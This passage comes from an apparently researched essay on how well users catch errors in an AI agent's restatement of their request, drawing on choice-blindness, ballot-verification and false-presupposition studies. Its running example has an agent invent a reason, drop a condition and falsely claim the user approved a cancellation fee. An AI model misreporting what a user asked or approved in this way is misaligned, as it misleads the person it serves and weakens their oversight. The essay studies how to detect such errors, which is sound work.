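Across both versions, people later picked out about 65% of the swaps they hadn't reported. In the version with photographs, ten participants never objected, but on average they later identified 6.7 of their eight swaps correctly. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People who reported only some swaps commonly said they had thought they pressed the wrong key or the computer had made an error.

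The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Pupils widened more after swaps than after faithful trials, even when participants said nothing. Grassi and colleagues conclude that choice blindness is mostly reluctance to report the swap.

That conclusion may be too strong. People picked out the swaps only after seeing eight of them and learning about the trick, so some may have worked out the answers instead of remembering that they had noticed. Wider pupils don't prove awareness either, because another team had found similar widening and attributed it to mental effort. With faces, which the original experiment also used, people failed to pick out 71% of the swaps they hadn't reported.

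Reluctance to speak up also explains other experiments poorly. All but three participants in Stille and colleagues' study corrected at least one answer, so nearly all of them were willing to contradict what they had supposedly written. Most of those who did also accepted another altered answer. In the first experiment in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, by Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, participants could object by clicking a button labelled "I chose the other card". The control group still objected to only 18% of swaps. The button was among six others, such as "Eyes" and "Nose", and nobody had explained it, which may have discouraged some people from using it. But if awkwardness were the main problem, the button would probably have helped more.

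Noticing a swap without objecting doesn't change the correction rate, but it matters to a designer who wants to raise that rate. With colour photographs, people reported 56% of swaps at the time and may have noticed as many as 92%, so they objected to at least about 61% of the swaps they noticed. If they did notice 92%, encouraging people to object would help most. In Wu's experiment, at least 60% of the swaps probably went unnoticed, and making it easier to object would not have helped with those.

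### What makes an objection more likely

People are more likely to object when they were confident in the original answer. Grassi and colleagues found this in both versions of their experiment, and Marchant and colleagues cite earlier work with the same result. In the park survey, people caught more reversals of statements they had rated near the ends of the scale, but they still missed 31% of reversals of the most extreme ratings, 1 and 9.

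The size of the change probably matters too, but it is hard to separate from the strength of the opinion. Reversing a 9 moves it to 1, while reversing a 6 only moves it to 4, so Hall and colleagues always made the biggest changes to the strongest opinions. Stille and colleagues chose the size of each change themselves. The answers people corrected had moved 60 mm on average, compared with 49 mm for those they accepted. An earlier study of voters' opinions found no such relationship, perhaps because its changes were smaller.

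Evidence is mixed on whether swaps are harder to notice when the options are similar. Johansson and colleagues found that swaps between similar-looking faces were no harder to catch than swaps between less similar ones. Grassi and colleagues found that people reported fewer swaps when the two faces were similarly attractive, but this made no clear difference for colour photographs.

In some studies, people notice more changes to their answers when they care about the subject. People who called themselves politically active caught more reversals when rating current issues than when rating abstract principles. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of swaps. But Grassi and colleagues found no improvement when they offered some participants a better chance in a prize draw, and *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate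 Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* states a negative result in its title.

Personal traits are much less useful for predicting who will notice a change. In the park survey, people who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching reversals. Neither age nor gender predicted correction in that survey or in the kidnapping study. Marchant and colleagues report that earlier studies repeatedly found no link between choice blindness and either compliance or wanting to make a good impression. To predict which bad restatements users will catch, a company would do better to look at which parts of a request the user was sure about than to try to identify careful users.

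Agents can invent the most when users are vague. If a user writes "somewhere quieter" without having thought about the budget, the agent may assume they want somewhere cheaper. The user has no firm view on price to check this against, and may accept it as easily as Wu's participants accepted the response they had rejected.

Expecting mistakes also helps, but only briefly. In the same experiment by Marchant and colleagues, a fake Windows error interrupted the task, and an actor playing a researcher came to fix it. When the actor seemed incompetent, participants caught 44% of the next swaps, compared with 11% when he seemed competent. By the final swap, the two groups no longer clearly differed. The same brief effect appeared in two further experiments, one of them online with 442 people, in which the researchers set expectations before the task began. False alarms stayed below 5% in every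 group, although in the later experiments they were slightly more common among people who had reason to doubt the researchers.

An agent that usually gets things right may have the same effect as the competent actor. Users would have little reason to expect a mistake, and might blame themselves when something looked odd. A general warning may not be enough. Marchant and colleagues describe a line-up study in which warning people about possible mistakes did not raise the detection rate, though it may have helped them notice errors sooner.

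### Which results apply to an agent's restatement

None of these experiments deliberately changed an AI agent's restatement of a user's written request, though some came much closer to doing so than others.

| Experiment | What people had given | What they got back | Objections at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | A choice between two AI responses | The other response | 9% |
| Johansson and colleagues | A choice between two faces | The other face | 13% |
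| Marchant and colleagues (first experiment, control group) | A choice between two faces | The other face, with a button for objecting | 18% |
| Hall and colleagues | Their opinions | The opposite opinion, read aloud and summed up | 41% |
| Grassi and colleagues | A choice between two pictures | The other picture, for five seconds | 56–60% |
| Stille and colleagues | What they remembered of a film | A different answer, read aloud | 61% |

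The studies of opinions and of the kidnapping film probably apply best to AI restatements, because people had given the answers themselves a few minutes earlier. Another person then put those answers into words, and some of what came back was accurate, as it would be in most altered restatements. Wu's experiment is probably less applicable, even though it involves AI, because its participants only chose between texts they hadn't written.

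These two studies suggest that people correct about 41–61% of large changes to their own answers. In both studies someone read the false version aloud, so this range assumes that people took it in, but users can skip a restatement on a screen. If only 60% of them read it, as in the earlier made-up example, the correction rate would fall to about 25–37%.

Real users could do better than this because they want the task done properly, their original message is often still on the screen, and a confirmation prompt asks them to check. Johansson and colleagues were sure that most of their participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if told to look for them. That may have been too optimistic, since Johansson later co-wrote a paper, cited by Marchant and colleagues, whose title says that failures to notice false feedback "persist in explicit detection tasks".

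Users could also do worse, because many altered restatements make much smaller changes, such as turning "about twelve" into "twelve." By contrast, Hall and colleagues reversed people's opinions, and Stille and colleagues moved marks by more than half the length of the line on average.

Invented premises also differ from all of these planted changes because they add to what a person said rather than replace part of it. Each participant in the experiments had given a real answer that contradicted the false one, but the user in the Harbour Room example never mentioned price. When the agent says that the booking is too expensive, the user has nothing in the request to compare it with and has to realise that they never said it.

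## Getting users to read the restatement

Most of the choice-blindness experiments made people attend to the false answer. An agent's restatement appears on a screen, often above a button that dismisses it, so users can move on without reading it.

Elections offer some of the closest evidence on how many people would read the restatement. Some American voters choose candidates on the touchscreen of a *ballot-marking device*, which then prints their choices on paper. The voter carries the paper to a scanner, which counts it. A hacked or faulty machine could show the right choices on the screen and print different ones. An audit wouldn't reveal this, because auditors check the count against the paper, and only the voter knows which choices should be on it.

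Like an agent, the machine turns a person's request into its own version, and the machine's version is the one that takes effect.

### Altered ballots in a mock polling place

For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They told 241 visitors that the study was about how easy a new voting machine was to use. The ballot had 13 races from the city's latest midterm election. At the end, the touchscreen showed an accurate summary of each person's choices, but the machine changed one race on every printout by removing a vote, adding one or switching one to another candidate.

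An observer recorded whether each person looked at the printout for at least two seconds. Without any help, 40% did, and 6.6% told a poll worker about the error. When asked in a survey straight afterwards whether they had noticed anything odd, 7.8% correctly described the change. Few people therefore noticed the change without reporting it, unlike in some of the choice-blindness experiments.

The researchers then tried six ways to get more people to check.

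| Help given | People | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| Spoken reminder at check-in to review the printout | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| Spoken reminder at the scanner that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| Question at the scanner: "Have you carefully reviewed each selection on your printed ballot?" | 31 | 39% | 13% |
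| List of candidates to vote for, plus the official-record reminder | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| List of candidates to vote for, plus the question | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The sign made no measurable difference, and 11 of the 30 people who walked up to it never noticed it. The reminder at check-in didn't clearly help either. Poll workers had more success when they spoke to voters at the scanner, after the machine had printed the ballot. Bernhard and colleagues connect this to *post-completion errors*, in which people forget a step that comes after they have achieved their main goal, such as taking their card from a cash machine after taking the money. Users who have just typed a request may feel finished, as voters do once they have chosen their candidates.

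Prompting people to look at the paper did not always make them check it. When poll workers said that the paper was the official record, 23 of 25 people looked at it, but only four reported the error. A two-second glance counted as looking, but nobody can check 13 races in that time. Across the experiments with usable timings, people who noticed the error took an average of 121 seconds between printing and scanning, compared with 43 seconds for those who missed it.

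The best results came from giving people a written list of candidates and then asking whether they had reviewed each selection. Of those 21 people, 18 reported the error, compared with only five of the 13 who got the same list with the official-record reminder. The groups were small, but the question may have worked better because it prompted people to check the selections one by one, while the reminder only gave them a fact.

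The list was random and didn't reflect whom people wanted to elect. Eight of the 34 people who received it didn't vote as it instructed, and only one of those eight noticed the error, compared with 73% of those who followed it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people trying hard to carry out unfamiliar instructions. Bernhard and colleagues recommend that voters bring lists of their own choices, but they didn't test this.

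### Failing to look and failing to notice

An overall detection rate combines people who never looked with people who looked and missed the change. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) measured these groups separately. Its 108 participants, from the Houston area, were given a list of candidates to vote for and kept it throughout. The ballot had either 5 or 40 contests, and the printout changed either one vote or 40% of them.

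Only 25 people examined the printout, and 19 of those 25 found at least one change. The two rates multiply in the same way as the first two factors of the correction rate:

25/108 × 19/25 = 0.231 × 0.76 = 0.176

The overall detection rate was therefore 17.6%. It would have been 76% if everyone had looked and had checked as well as these 25 people did, but only 23% if the same 25 people had checked perfectly.

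With reminders, 44% of people examined the printout, compared with 2% without them. The reminders included text on the screen before and after voting, and spoken instructions before voting and after printing, so the experiment can't show which of these worked. People also examined short printouts more often than long ones, looking at 33% of those with 5 contests and 14% of those with 40. They examined two printout designs at the same rate, 23%, perhaps because people decide whether to read a page before they have seen much of it.

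Kortum and colleagues conclude that people can find errors but mostly don't try. This seems to conflict with the Ann Arbor results, where most people who looked still missed the error. The table below separates looking at the printout from finding the error in both studies, assuming that everyone who reported an error had looked.

| Group | Looked | Caught a change, of those who looked | Caught a change, of everyone |
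|---|---|---|---|
| Bernhard and colleagues, no help | 40% | 17% | 7% |
| Bernhard and colleagues, official-record reminder | 92% | 17% | 16% |
| Bernhard and colleagues, list and question | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Kortum and colleagues, everyone | 23% | 76% | 18% |

In Ann Arbor, the official-record reminder more than doubled the share of people who looked at the printout, but it didn't make those who looked any better at catching the error. In the two groups that had a list, 23 of the 33 people who looked (70%) reported the error, while most of those who looked without a list missed it. The rate was similar in Houston, at 76%, where everyone had a list. Both results suggest that people can check a printout against something written down.

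The 76% comes from only 25 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 89%. Some of their ballots also had many changes to find. People who chose to look may have been more careful than those who didn't. A 2022 ballot experiment avoided this last problem by making checking compulsory.

### How long real voters look

Kortum and colleagues expected more people to check in a real election, where the votes count. Two sets of observations support this, but they also show how little time people spend checking.

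DeMillo, Kadel and Marks watched 87 voters at a primary election in Gatlinburg, Tennessee, in 2018. According to Appel, a computer scientist who summarised their study, 47% put the printout into the scanner without looking at it. The rest looked at it for an average of 3.9 seconds, or about a fifth of a second for each of the ballot's 18 contests.

Georgia commissioned a much larger study, in which observers timed over 4,000 voters in 39 precincts during the November 2020 election. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution obtained the results through a public records request.

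| Time spent looking at the printout | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Less than one second | 31% |
| One to five seconds | 30% |
| More than five seconds | 19% |

The newspaper's headline figure was the 49% who had looked for at least a second. Georgia's secretary of state said this showed that voters do review their ballots, while critics said it exposed a flaw in the system. The data could support either view, because the share who "looked" is 80%, 49% or 19% depending on how many seconds count as looking.

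In a mock election for Los Angeles County's new voting system, 41 of 81 voters checked their printouts and took about two minutes longer to vote than those who didn't. In *A Review of the Literature on Voter Verification and Ballot Review*, Quesenbery, Chapman and colleagues (2024) interpret the extra time as a sign of careful checking.

DeMillo and colleagues also tested whether voters could tell a wrong ballot from the right one. At another Tennessee primary, they stood 150 feet from the polling place, showed voters an unmarked ballot and asked if it was the one they had just used. When the ballot had the wrong candidates for one office, 44% objected. But 14% also objected to the correct ballot, so some of the 44% may have been guessing. These voters had to rely entirely on memory, and Quesenbery and colleagues point out that researchers still don't know how much ordinary ballot checking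 relies on it.

Interviews help explain why people skip the printout. Chapman, Baumeister and Quesenbery (2024), in *How Voters Review and Verify Ballots*, watched 35 people vote once by hand and once on a machine, then interviewed them. Some said they hadn't expected the printout to differ from the screen. Fewer than half knew that their votes counted only when the paper went into the ballot box. Others thought the machine had already recorded their votes and that the paper was a backup or a receipt. One person from Los Angeles said, "I thought it was just my copy to keep."

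The machines' instructions encouraged this misunderstanding. They told voters to check the screen carefully before printing, using phrases such as "last chance", and one machine warned that voters couldn't make changes afterwards. Voters could in fact still catch a mistake after printing, but those who believed the warning had no practical reason to read the printout.

### Review screens and slower checking

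Before researchers studied printouts, they studied the *review screen*, which lists a voter's choices at the end of an electronic ballot. The screen is harder to avoid than a printout, but voters can still move on without reading it.

*The Usability of Electronic Voting Machines* (Everett, 2007) found that over 60% of voters missed changes on this screen. In the first of two experiments, the machine added or removed two or eight entire contests, and 32% of people noticed. In the second, it changed one, two or eight votes, and 37% noticed. The number of changes made no clear difference, so many people probably read very little. If they had read every line and occasionally missed something, they should have been much more likely to notice at least one of eight changes than to notice a single change.

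Campbell and Byrne, in *Now Do Voters Notice Review Screen Anomalies?*, tried to improve on this in 2009. They explicitly told 108 voters to check the screen, highlighted missing votes in red-orange and added each candidate's party. This time 50% noticed the changes. Much of the improvement seems to have come from the highlighting, since 61% noticed missing votes but only 39% noticed votes switched to another candidate.

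Two-thirds of the participants said they had checked the screen very carefully, but 29% of that group had missed the changes. People can read carelessly without realizing it, so a survey that asks users whether they read a restatement will probably overestimate how many did.

The highest detection rate came from a system that slowed people down. Quesenbery and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Gilbert and colleagues in which the review screen showed only four contests at a time. 74% of people caught a change on this screen, and another 16% caught one on a printout afterwards, for a total of 90%. The 110 participants were university students and staff, who voted for cartoon characters. The slower screen probably helped, but the experiment also differed from earlier ones in other ways, which may explain part of the result.

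### What each side recommends

Kortum and colleagues see low detection as mainly a problem of motivation and education. They suggest testing written instructions, signs, reminders from poll workers, a place where voters are expected to check their ballots, and a short enforced wait before scanning. The Center for Civic Design's *Ensuring that voters verify their ballot needs a holistic approach* recommends reminders throughout the voting process, starting at check-in. In Ann Arbor, neither the sign nor the check-in reminder clearly helped when used alone, which raises some doubt about those two ideas, but they might still help when combined with a later reminder.

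Others would rather not depend on checking. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, argue that voters should mark paper ballots by hand, since a pen can't secretly change a vote, with machines only for people who need assistive technology. Verified Voting (2020), an organisation that works on election technology, wants each voter to be able to choose between marking by hand and using a machine. Bernhard and colleagues recommend spoken reminders and written lists wherever machines are already in use, but consider hand-marked ballots safer until someone shows that voters can reliably check printouts in real elections.

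Marking by hand has its own drawbacks. In the interviews by Chapman and colleagues, 11 of the 35 people made a mistake on the hand-marked ballot, and only one of them fixed it. On the machines, 16 people made mistakes and 11 fixed them, because the machine flagged missing votes and made changes easy.

An agent can let users enter the most important details themselves, much as voters mark a paper ballot by hand. The user could enter the number of guests and the highest acceptable fee in a form, and ordinary software could prevent the agent from changing those values. The user would then have no restatement of those details to check. They could still type the wrong number, and filling in a form for every request would remove much of the point of having an agent.

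Elections also have a protection that individual users lack, because a few alert voters can help protect everyone else. Kortum and colleagues cite an argument that a single voter who catches a machine altering votes can be enough to make officials examine it. Bernhard and colleagues are less optimistic. They calculate that if an attacker changed just enough votes to overturn a 1% margin, and voters corrected 20% of the altered ballots, a polling place with 1,000 voters would receive only about 1.25 complaints. If voters corrected 80%, it would receive 20. In the Harbour Room example, a complaint from another user might help the developer fix the agent, but it wouldn't stop this user from paying the cancellation fee.

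### Prompts people will read more than once

The ballot studies suggest fairly clearly that an agent should show a confirmation prompt after writing the restatement and before acting, and should wait for an answer. A general warning in a help page or at the start of a session is more like the check-in reminder. Bernhard and colleagues also cite a computer security study which found that people were far more likely to heed warnings about fraudulent websites when the warnings interrupted them.

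The prompt should also make clear what the user is approving. Someone who thinks the agent will still follow their original message may treat the restatement as a receipt, as some voters did with the printout. Wording such as "I'll act on this version" gives them a reason to read it. The official-record reminder suggests that such wording alone would get people to glance at the text, so the prompt should also say what to check, such as the date, the number of guests and the fee.

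The ballot studies can't show how people would respond to their hundredth prompt. Participants typically voted once or twice, while someone using a coding agent might see many permission requests in a day. *Habituation* is the tendency to respond less to something the more often it appears. If it affects confirmation prompts, reading rates from a single mock election will overstate how often people read prompts in a product they use every day. The extra alertness in the experiments by Marchant and colleagues also faded quickly.

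Users may also have good reasons to stop reading. Suppose that one restatement in 100 contains an important change and each takes ten seconds to read. A user who reads them all spends about 17 minutes per altered restatement, and may still miss the change. That is a poor use of time if the agent is renaming a file, which the user can easily undo, but well worth it if the agent is about to delete a year of photographs.

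Developers can easily measure how often users approve restatements, but a high approval rate doesn't show whether users read them. If 97% of restatements are faithful, users who catch every alteration will approve 97%, and users who always click "yes" without reading will approve 100%.

Response times are more useful. The altered restatement in the Harbour Room example has 27 words, which take about seven seconds to read at 240 words a minute. A user who approves it after one second can't have read it all. A slow response is weaker evidence that the user did read it, because they may have been doing something else.

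One remedy is to ask less often. *Alternative Review Screen Design for Electronic Voting Systems* compared three ways of confirming votes: after each choice, once at the end, or both. All three were about equally effective, and confirming once at the end was the most efficient. An agent could similarly combine several small confirmations into one, but it can't always wait until the end. At the latest, it has to confirm just before the first action that the user can't easily undo, such as sending an email or paying a deposit.

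An agent could also ask for confirmation only before actions with serious consequences. Users might then read more of the prompts about serious actions, even if they read fewer prompts in total. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent asks for confirmation 20 times a day, including twice before serious actions, and the user reads 20% of the prompts. On average, the user reads four prompts a day, but only 0.4 of them concern serious actions. If the agent asks only about the two serious actions and the user now reads 80% of the prompts, the user reads an average of 1.6 prompts a day, all about serious actions. However, the user no longer sees the other 18 restatements, including any that would have revealed an error early.

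The gain depends on users reading a larger share of prompts when prompts are rarer, which a developer should test with real users. It also depends on the agent asking at the right times. In the Harbour Room example, the agent wrongly believes the user has already approved the cancellation fee. If it asks only when it thinks it lacks permission, it won't ask about the fee. A rule based on the action itself would be safer. For example, ordinary software could require confirmation before any payment above a certain amount, whatever the agent believes the user has said.

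Claude Code further reduces the number of prompts by having a second model review actions. But a reviewer given only the agent's version of the request can't detect that the user never approved the fee, so it needs the user's own words.

### Where a restatement differs from a ballot

A ballot has a fixed set of contests and options, so a voter can easily check whether the name selected for governor is the one they wanted. A restatement is free text, and even a faithful one will usually use different words from the request. "Find a less noisy venue" is a fair restatement of "find somewhere quieter", but "find a cheaper, quieter room" adds a requirement about price. The user has to compare meanings, which takes more effort than matching names and leaves more room for false alarms.

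Omissions are also easier to see on a ballot than in a restatement. If a vote disappears, the summary printout in Ann Arbor shows "NO SELECTION" beside the contest, but a condition dropped from a restatement leaves no gap. Campbell and Byrne's participants caught blanks more often than any other kind of change.

A ballot also doesn't give reasons for a vote, so none of these studies tested anything quite like "because it is too expensive". The nearest equivalent is Everett's first experiment, in which the machine added or removed whole contests. Only 32% of participants noticed any change, even though they had never seen the extra contests before.

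In other ways, getting people to read a restatement should be easier. The voters in Ann Arbor had already seen an accurate summary on the screen, so the printout seemed to repeat it. A restatement may be the user's first chance to see how the agent understood the request, and it is often much shorter than a ballot. More than 40% of users might read a short prompt the first time they see one. But the ballot studies give no reason to expect readers to catch an invented premise as easily as a wrong name on a list.

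## Wording that hides an invented premise and wording that exposes it

Users who read every word of a restatement can still miss a change in the meaning of their request. Psychologists have studied such failures since the 1960s, mostly with short stories, trivia questions and films of car accidents. None of the experiments below used an agent's restatement, but they suggest that an agent's wording affects which changes its user will notice.

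### People keep the meaning and lose the words

In a 1967 experiment, 96 people listened to 24 recorded passages. After each passage, they heard a test sentence and said whether it was identical to a sentence in the passage or changed. Some changes altered the meaning, while others altered only the form, such as from active to passive. When the test came immediately after the original sentence, people did well on every kind of change. After another 80 syllables of the passage, they still did well on changes of meaning but little better than chance on changes of form.

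The Harbour Room restatement has about 40 syllables, so a user who first reads a short progress report could easily have read more than 80 by the end of the restatement. People may remember a request they wrote themselves for longer than a passage they heard, but this experiment didn't test that.

Fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed later, holds that people store exact words and gist separately, and that the exact words fade faster. Long, Johns and Jonathan write that most theories of reading similarly distinguish a record of the explicit ideas in a text from a model of its overall meaning.

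This suggests that people can recognise a change of meaning after they have forgotten the wording, which is partly good news for confirmation steps. But a user may remember only the gist of their request, such as "this venue is wrong, find a better one", and an invented reason like "too expensive" fits that well. "About twelve" and "twelve" have almost the same gist, so the user may not remember having written "about".

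Remembering the exact words wouldn't solve the problem either, since even a faithful restatement usually changes them.

### A wrong term that fits

Asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. Erickson and Mattson first reported this failure to notice a wrong but fitting term, called the *Moses illusion*, in 1981. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) lists their results beside those of later studies. In one experiment, which used only four such questions, people missed the wrong term 52% of the time, although Erickson and Mattson checked that they knew the right one. In a second experiment, people judged whether statements were true, and the miss rate was 27%.

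One explanation is that people check only roughly whether a sentence matches what they know. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, point out that Moses and Noah have a lot in common; for example, both are male leaders in the Bible. People are much more likely to object if the question names Nixon instead.

The rest of the sentence also affects whether people notice a false premise. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. Survivors don't need burying, but when the question described a plane crash, only 26–46% of people noticed, depending on the wording. When it described a bicycle crash, 73–93% did. People probably expect a plane crash to leave bodies, so burial seems to fit. Price is a similarly common reason for cancelling a venue, so the user in the Harbour Room example would be more likely to notice an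 unusual reason, such as "because you are moving to Peru".

Refreshing people's memory of the facts doesn't seem to help much. In Reder and Kusbit (1991), people who studied or memorised relevant facts just before answering still missed 31% of the wrong terms, compared with 35% when they hadn't, and Büttner records no effect on detection. A user can therefore remember the request clearly and still not use that memory, like the people in Wu's experiment who described the response they had actually chosen without noticing the swap.

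Extra time helps more, but people still miss most wrong terms. Beucler and colleagues told 100 people that some of their questions would be impossible to answer and showed them an example. Participants first had to answer within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, then could take as long as they liked to reconsider. They caught 20% of the wrong terms at first and 36% after reconsidering. They answered 92% of the sound questions correctly, so ignorance explains little of their failure to catch wrong terms. They were also less confident when they missed a wrong term than when they answered a sound question, which suggests that they sometimes sensed a problem without identifying it.

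The illusion gives agents a reason not to combine a restatement with another question. If an agent asks, "Should I look for a cheaper room nearby or further out?", the user is likely to think about distance and overlook "cheaper". Erickson and Mattson's participants missed errors less often in statements than in questions, which is consistent with this. But the questions appeared on a screen for five seconds each, while the statements came in a printed booklet.

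### Emphasis and its side effects

Brédart and Modolo (1988) asked French speakers to judge sentences like "It was Moses who put two of each animal on the Ark", where "Moses" is the wrong term. People missed the wrong term 9% of the time when it came after "It was", and 34% of the time when another part of the sentence came there instead. In a similar experiment by Brédart and Docquier (1989), people missed 14% of wrong terms that were underlined and in capitals, and 32% when the researchers emphasised a different word.

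Both experiments compared emphasis on the erroneous word with emphasis on another word. Some of the difference may therefore come from the second kind of emphasis drawing attention away from the error. An agent that prints the venue's name in bold could make an invented approval harder to notice.

Emphasis can also make people readier to object without making them better at telling wrong sentences from right ones. When Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) put wrong terms in capitals, people in one experiment caught 66% of them, compared with 53% without capitals. According to Büttner, people in that experiment became both better at telling wrong sentences from right ones and readier to object. In earlier experiments from the same paper, some or most of the effect seemed to come from readiness alone. In a confirmation step, that readiness would lead users to object to correct restatements.

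Making text harder to read has a similar drawback. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* reports that people caught more misleading questions in a hard-to-read font, but gave fewer correct answers to a question that wasn't misleading.

Asking people to be accurate looks more promising. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997) had Dutch speakers decide whether questions were correctly phrased. People missed 18% of the wrong terms when the instructions stressed accuracy, compared with 33% when the instructions balanced accuracy and speed. This fits the mock election in Ann Arbor, where asking voters whether they had reviewed each selection seemed to work better than telling them that the paper was the official record.

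### Changes outside the focus

The *focus* of a sentence is the part it presents as new or important. Lowder and Gordon (2015) explain in *Focus Takes Time* that a sentence such as "The girl who John kissed was Mary" treats the kiss as background and asserts that the girl was Mary, which puts "Mary" in focus.

Sturt, Sanford, Stewart and Dawydiak (2004) tested whether focus affects which changes readers notice. People read a short text twice, and one word could change the second time. One text described a night at the pub and ended, "It was Jamie who really liked the cider, apparently," which puts Jamie in focus. The researchers suggested that readers store an unfocused word such as "cider" only roughly, perhaps as "a drink", so they would miss a change to "beer" but notice a change to "music". As predicted, focus made the most difference when the new word was close in meaning to the old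 one.

Sanford, Price and Sanford (2009), in *Enhancement and suppression effects resulting from information structuring in sentences*, added a neutral sentence for comparison. Their 90 participants heard each text twice and then said whether anything had changed. In one text, the word "chair" changed to "seat" or "rock". "What Simon sat down on was the chair" put the focus on the chair, "Simon sat down on the chair" was neutral, and "It was Simon who sat down on the chair" put the focus on Simon.

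| Change | Word in focus | Neutral sentence | Focus on another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a similar meaning (chair to seat) | 81% | 66% | 56% |
| To a different meaning (chair to rock) | 91% | 83% | 74% |

Focusing on one word helped people notice changes to it and made changes elsewhere harder to notice. The speakers also stressed the focused words, which an agent can't do on a screen. But an eye-tracking experiment with 32 silent readers found a similar benefit when an earlier sentence created the focus. After reading that someone couldn't decide which seat to take, people caught 78% of changes such as "the seat by the exit" becoming "the seat by the door", compared with 66% without that lead-in. False alarms were no more common with the lead-in. *Shallow processing and attention capture in written and spoken discourse* reports that italics can help as well.

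Not every experiment has found such a clear effect. In *Change detection* (2010), people who read pairs of sentences in one language caught nearly all the changes regardless of focus, so focus could do little to improve detection. Single sentences may be easy to remember word for word. Vadinova and Pakholiuk adapted the eye-tracking experiment in *The influence of information structure on lexical activation in British English* and found only a tendency for people to react faster to changed words when those words were in focus.

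These tasks are also much easier than checking a restatement, because people knew that a word might change and the rest of the text stayed the same. Another problem is that both versions put the same word in focus, so some of the benefit may come from remembering the first version better. An agent controls the focus of its restatement but not of the user's request. The Moses experiments are better evidence here because they changed only the sentence people were checking.

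### Presupposition

A *presupposition* is something that has to be true for a sentence to make sense in its context. Someone who asks how fast a car was going "when it ran the stop sign" assumes there was a stop sign. One way to find a presupposition is to negate the sentence and check what is still assumed. "You have not approved the cancellation fee" still presupposes that there is a fee. A user could therefore reject the agent's claim that they approved the fee and still believe that the venue charges for cancelling.

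Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, suggests that listeners may accept a presupposition because they assume it refers to something already in memory. If they find no such memory, they may add the presupposed information as new.

In one of Loftus's experiments, 150 students watched a video of a car accident and answered a question about the speed of a white sports car. For half of them, the question included the words "when it passed the barn", although the video showed no barn. A week later, 17.3% of this group said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of the others. This is an early example of the misinformation effect, in which false information changes what people remember.

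Mentioning a barn might have been enough to make people report seeing one, so Loftus ran another experiment with 150 people and five objects or events that were missing from a film. One group got questions that presupposed them, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" Another group got direct questions, such as whether they had seen a school bus. A control group got neither. A week later, 29.2% of the presupposition group said they had seen the missing items, compared with 15.6% of the direct group and 8.4% of the control group.

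Even the choice between "the" and "a" can affect what people report seeing. Loftus describes an earlier study in which people were more likely to say they had seen something in a film when asked about "the broken headlight" than about "a broken headlight", whether or not the film showed it.

These experiments compare presupposing something with asking about it, not with asserting it. They also measure what people say afterwards, not whether they notice a falsehood as they read. In a closer comparison, Baker and Wagner (1987) asked people to underline false information in short paragraphs. People caught 80% of the false information placed in main clauses, which usually carry the assertion, and 69% of that in subordinate clauses, which often carry background. When "and" joined two clauses of equal rank, they caught 78–79%.

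Barton and Sanford found a much larger difference when the background was part of a word's meaning. People who read about burying "survivors" objected 60% of the time. The figure fell to 17.5% when the question called the people injured, wounded or maimed, words that only presuppose that they are alive. Adding "surviving" before those words, which states that fact outright, raised it to 66%.

Whether people accept a presupposition can depend on who they think it came from. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory*, showed 106 students slides of a car accident, then asked questions that presupposed four things missing from the slides. Two days later, students who didn't know where the questions came from said they had seen an average of 0.94 of the four. Among students who thought the lawyer for the driver at fault had written the questions, the average was 0.54, which was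 not clearly different from the 0.43 among students whose questions had no false presuppositions. A second experiment found the same pattern when the false details came from a bystander's or the driver's account.

A user has no obvious reason to think an agent is misleading them on purpose, so they may trust it as people trusted the bystander. But Dodd and Bradshaw also argue that listeners should doubt a speaker who couldn't know the facts. An agent has no information about why a user wants to cancel unless the user provides it. It could have looked up the venue's terms, though, so the user has less reason to doubt that there is a fee.

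An agent can also mislead without presupposing or stating the false detail. Loftus describes an experiment with Palmer in which people watched a film of a car accident and estimated the cars' speed. Some were asked about cars that "smashed into" each other, and others about cars that "hit" each other. A week later, the first group was more likely to report broken glass, although the film showed none and neither question mentioned it. This is only indirect evidence about text, because it concerns memory of a film. Still, if an agent writes "I'll find something more affordable", the user might later wrongly remember complaining about the price.

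### Which Harbour Room change is hardest to see

The restatement was, "You want to cancel Thursday's Harbour Room booking because it is too expensive, and find a cheaper, quieter room for twelve. You have approved the cancellation fee." The table ranks the restatement's five changes from hardest to easiest to notice, as predicted from these experiments.

| Change | What hides it | What could reveal it |
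|---|---|---|
| "About twelve" became "twelve" | The gist is almost the same, and the number itself is right | Very little |
| "If it's free to cancel" disappeared | There are no words on the screen to question | The last sentence mentions a fee |
| "Cheaper" appeared | It sits beside "quieter", which is right, and fits "too expensive" | The user never asked for it |
| "Because it is too expensive" appeared | It is a plausible reason in a subordinate clause | It gives the user a motive they may not recognise |
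| "You have approved the cancellation fee" appeared | It presupposes that there is a fee | It is a separate sentence about something the user would remember doing |

Nobody has tested this ranking, and the order of the middle three is largely guesswork. The missing condition would probably be harder to notice if the agent hadn't mentioned the fee. The false approval may be the easiest change to see, but it could do the user the most harm, so even a small miss rate would matter.

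### The same mistakes in plain view

The agent could express the same misunderstanding like this:

1. You want to cancel Thursday's Harbour Room booking and find a quieter room.
2. Your reason for cancelling is that the Harbour Room is too expensive.
3. The new room has to be cheaper.
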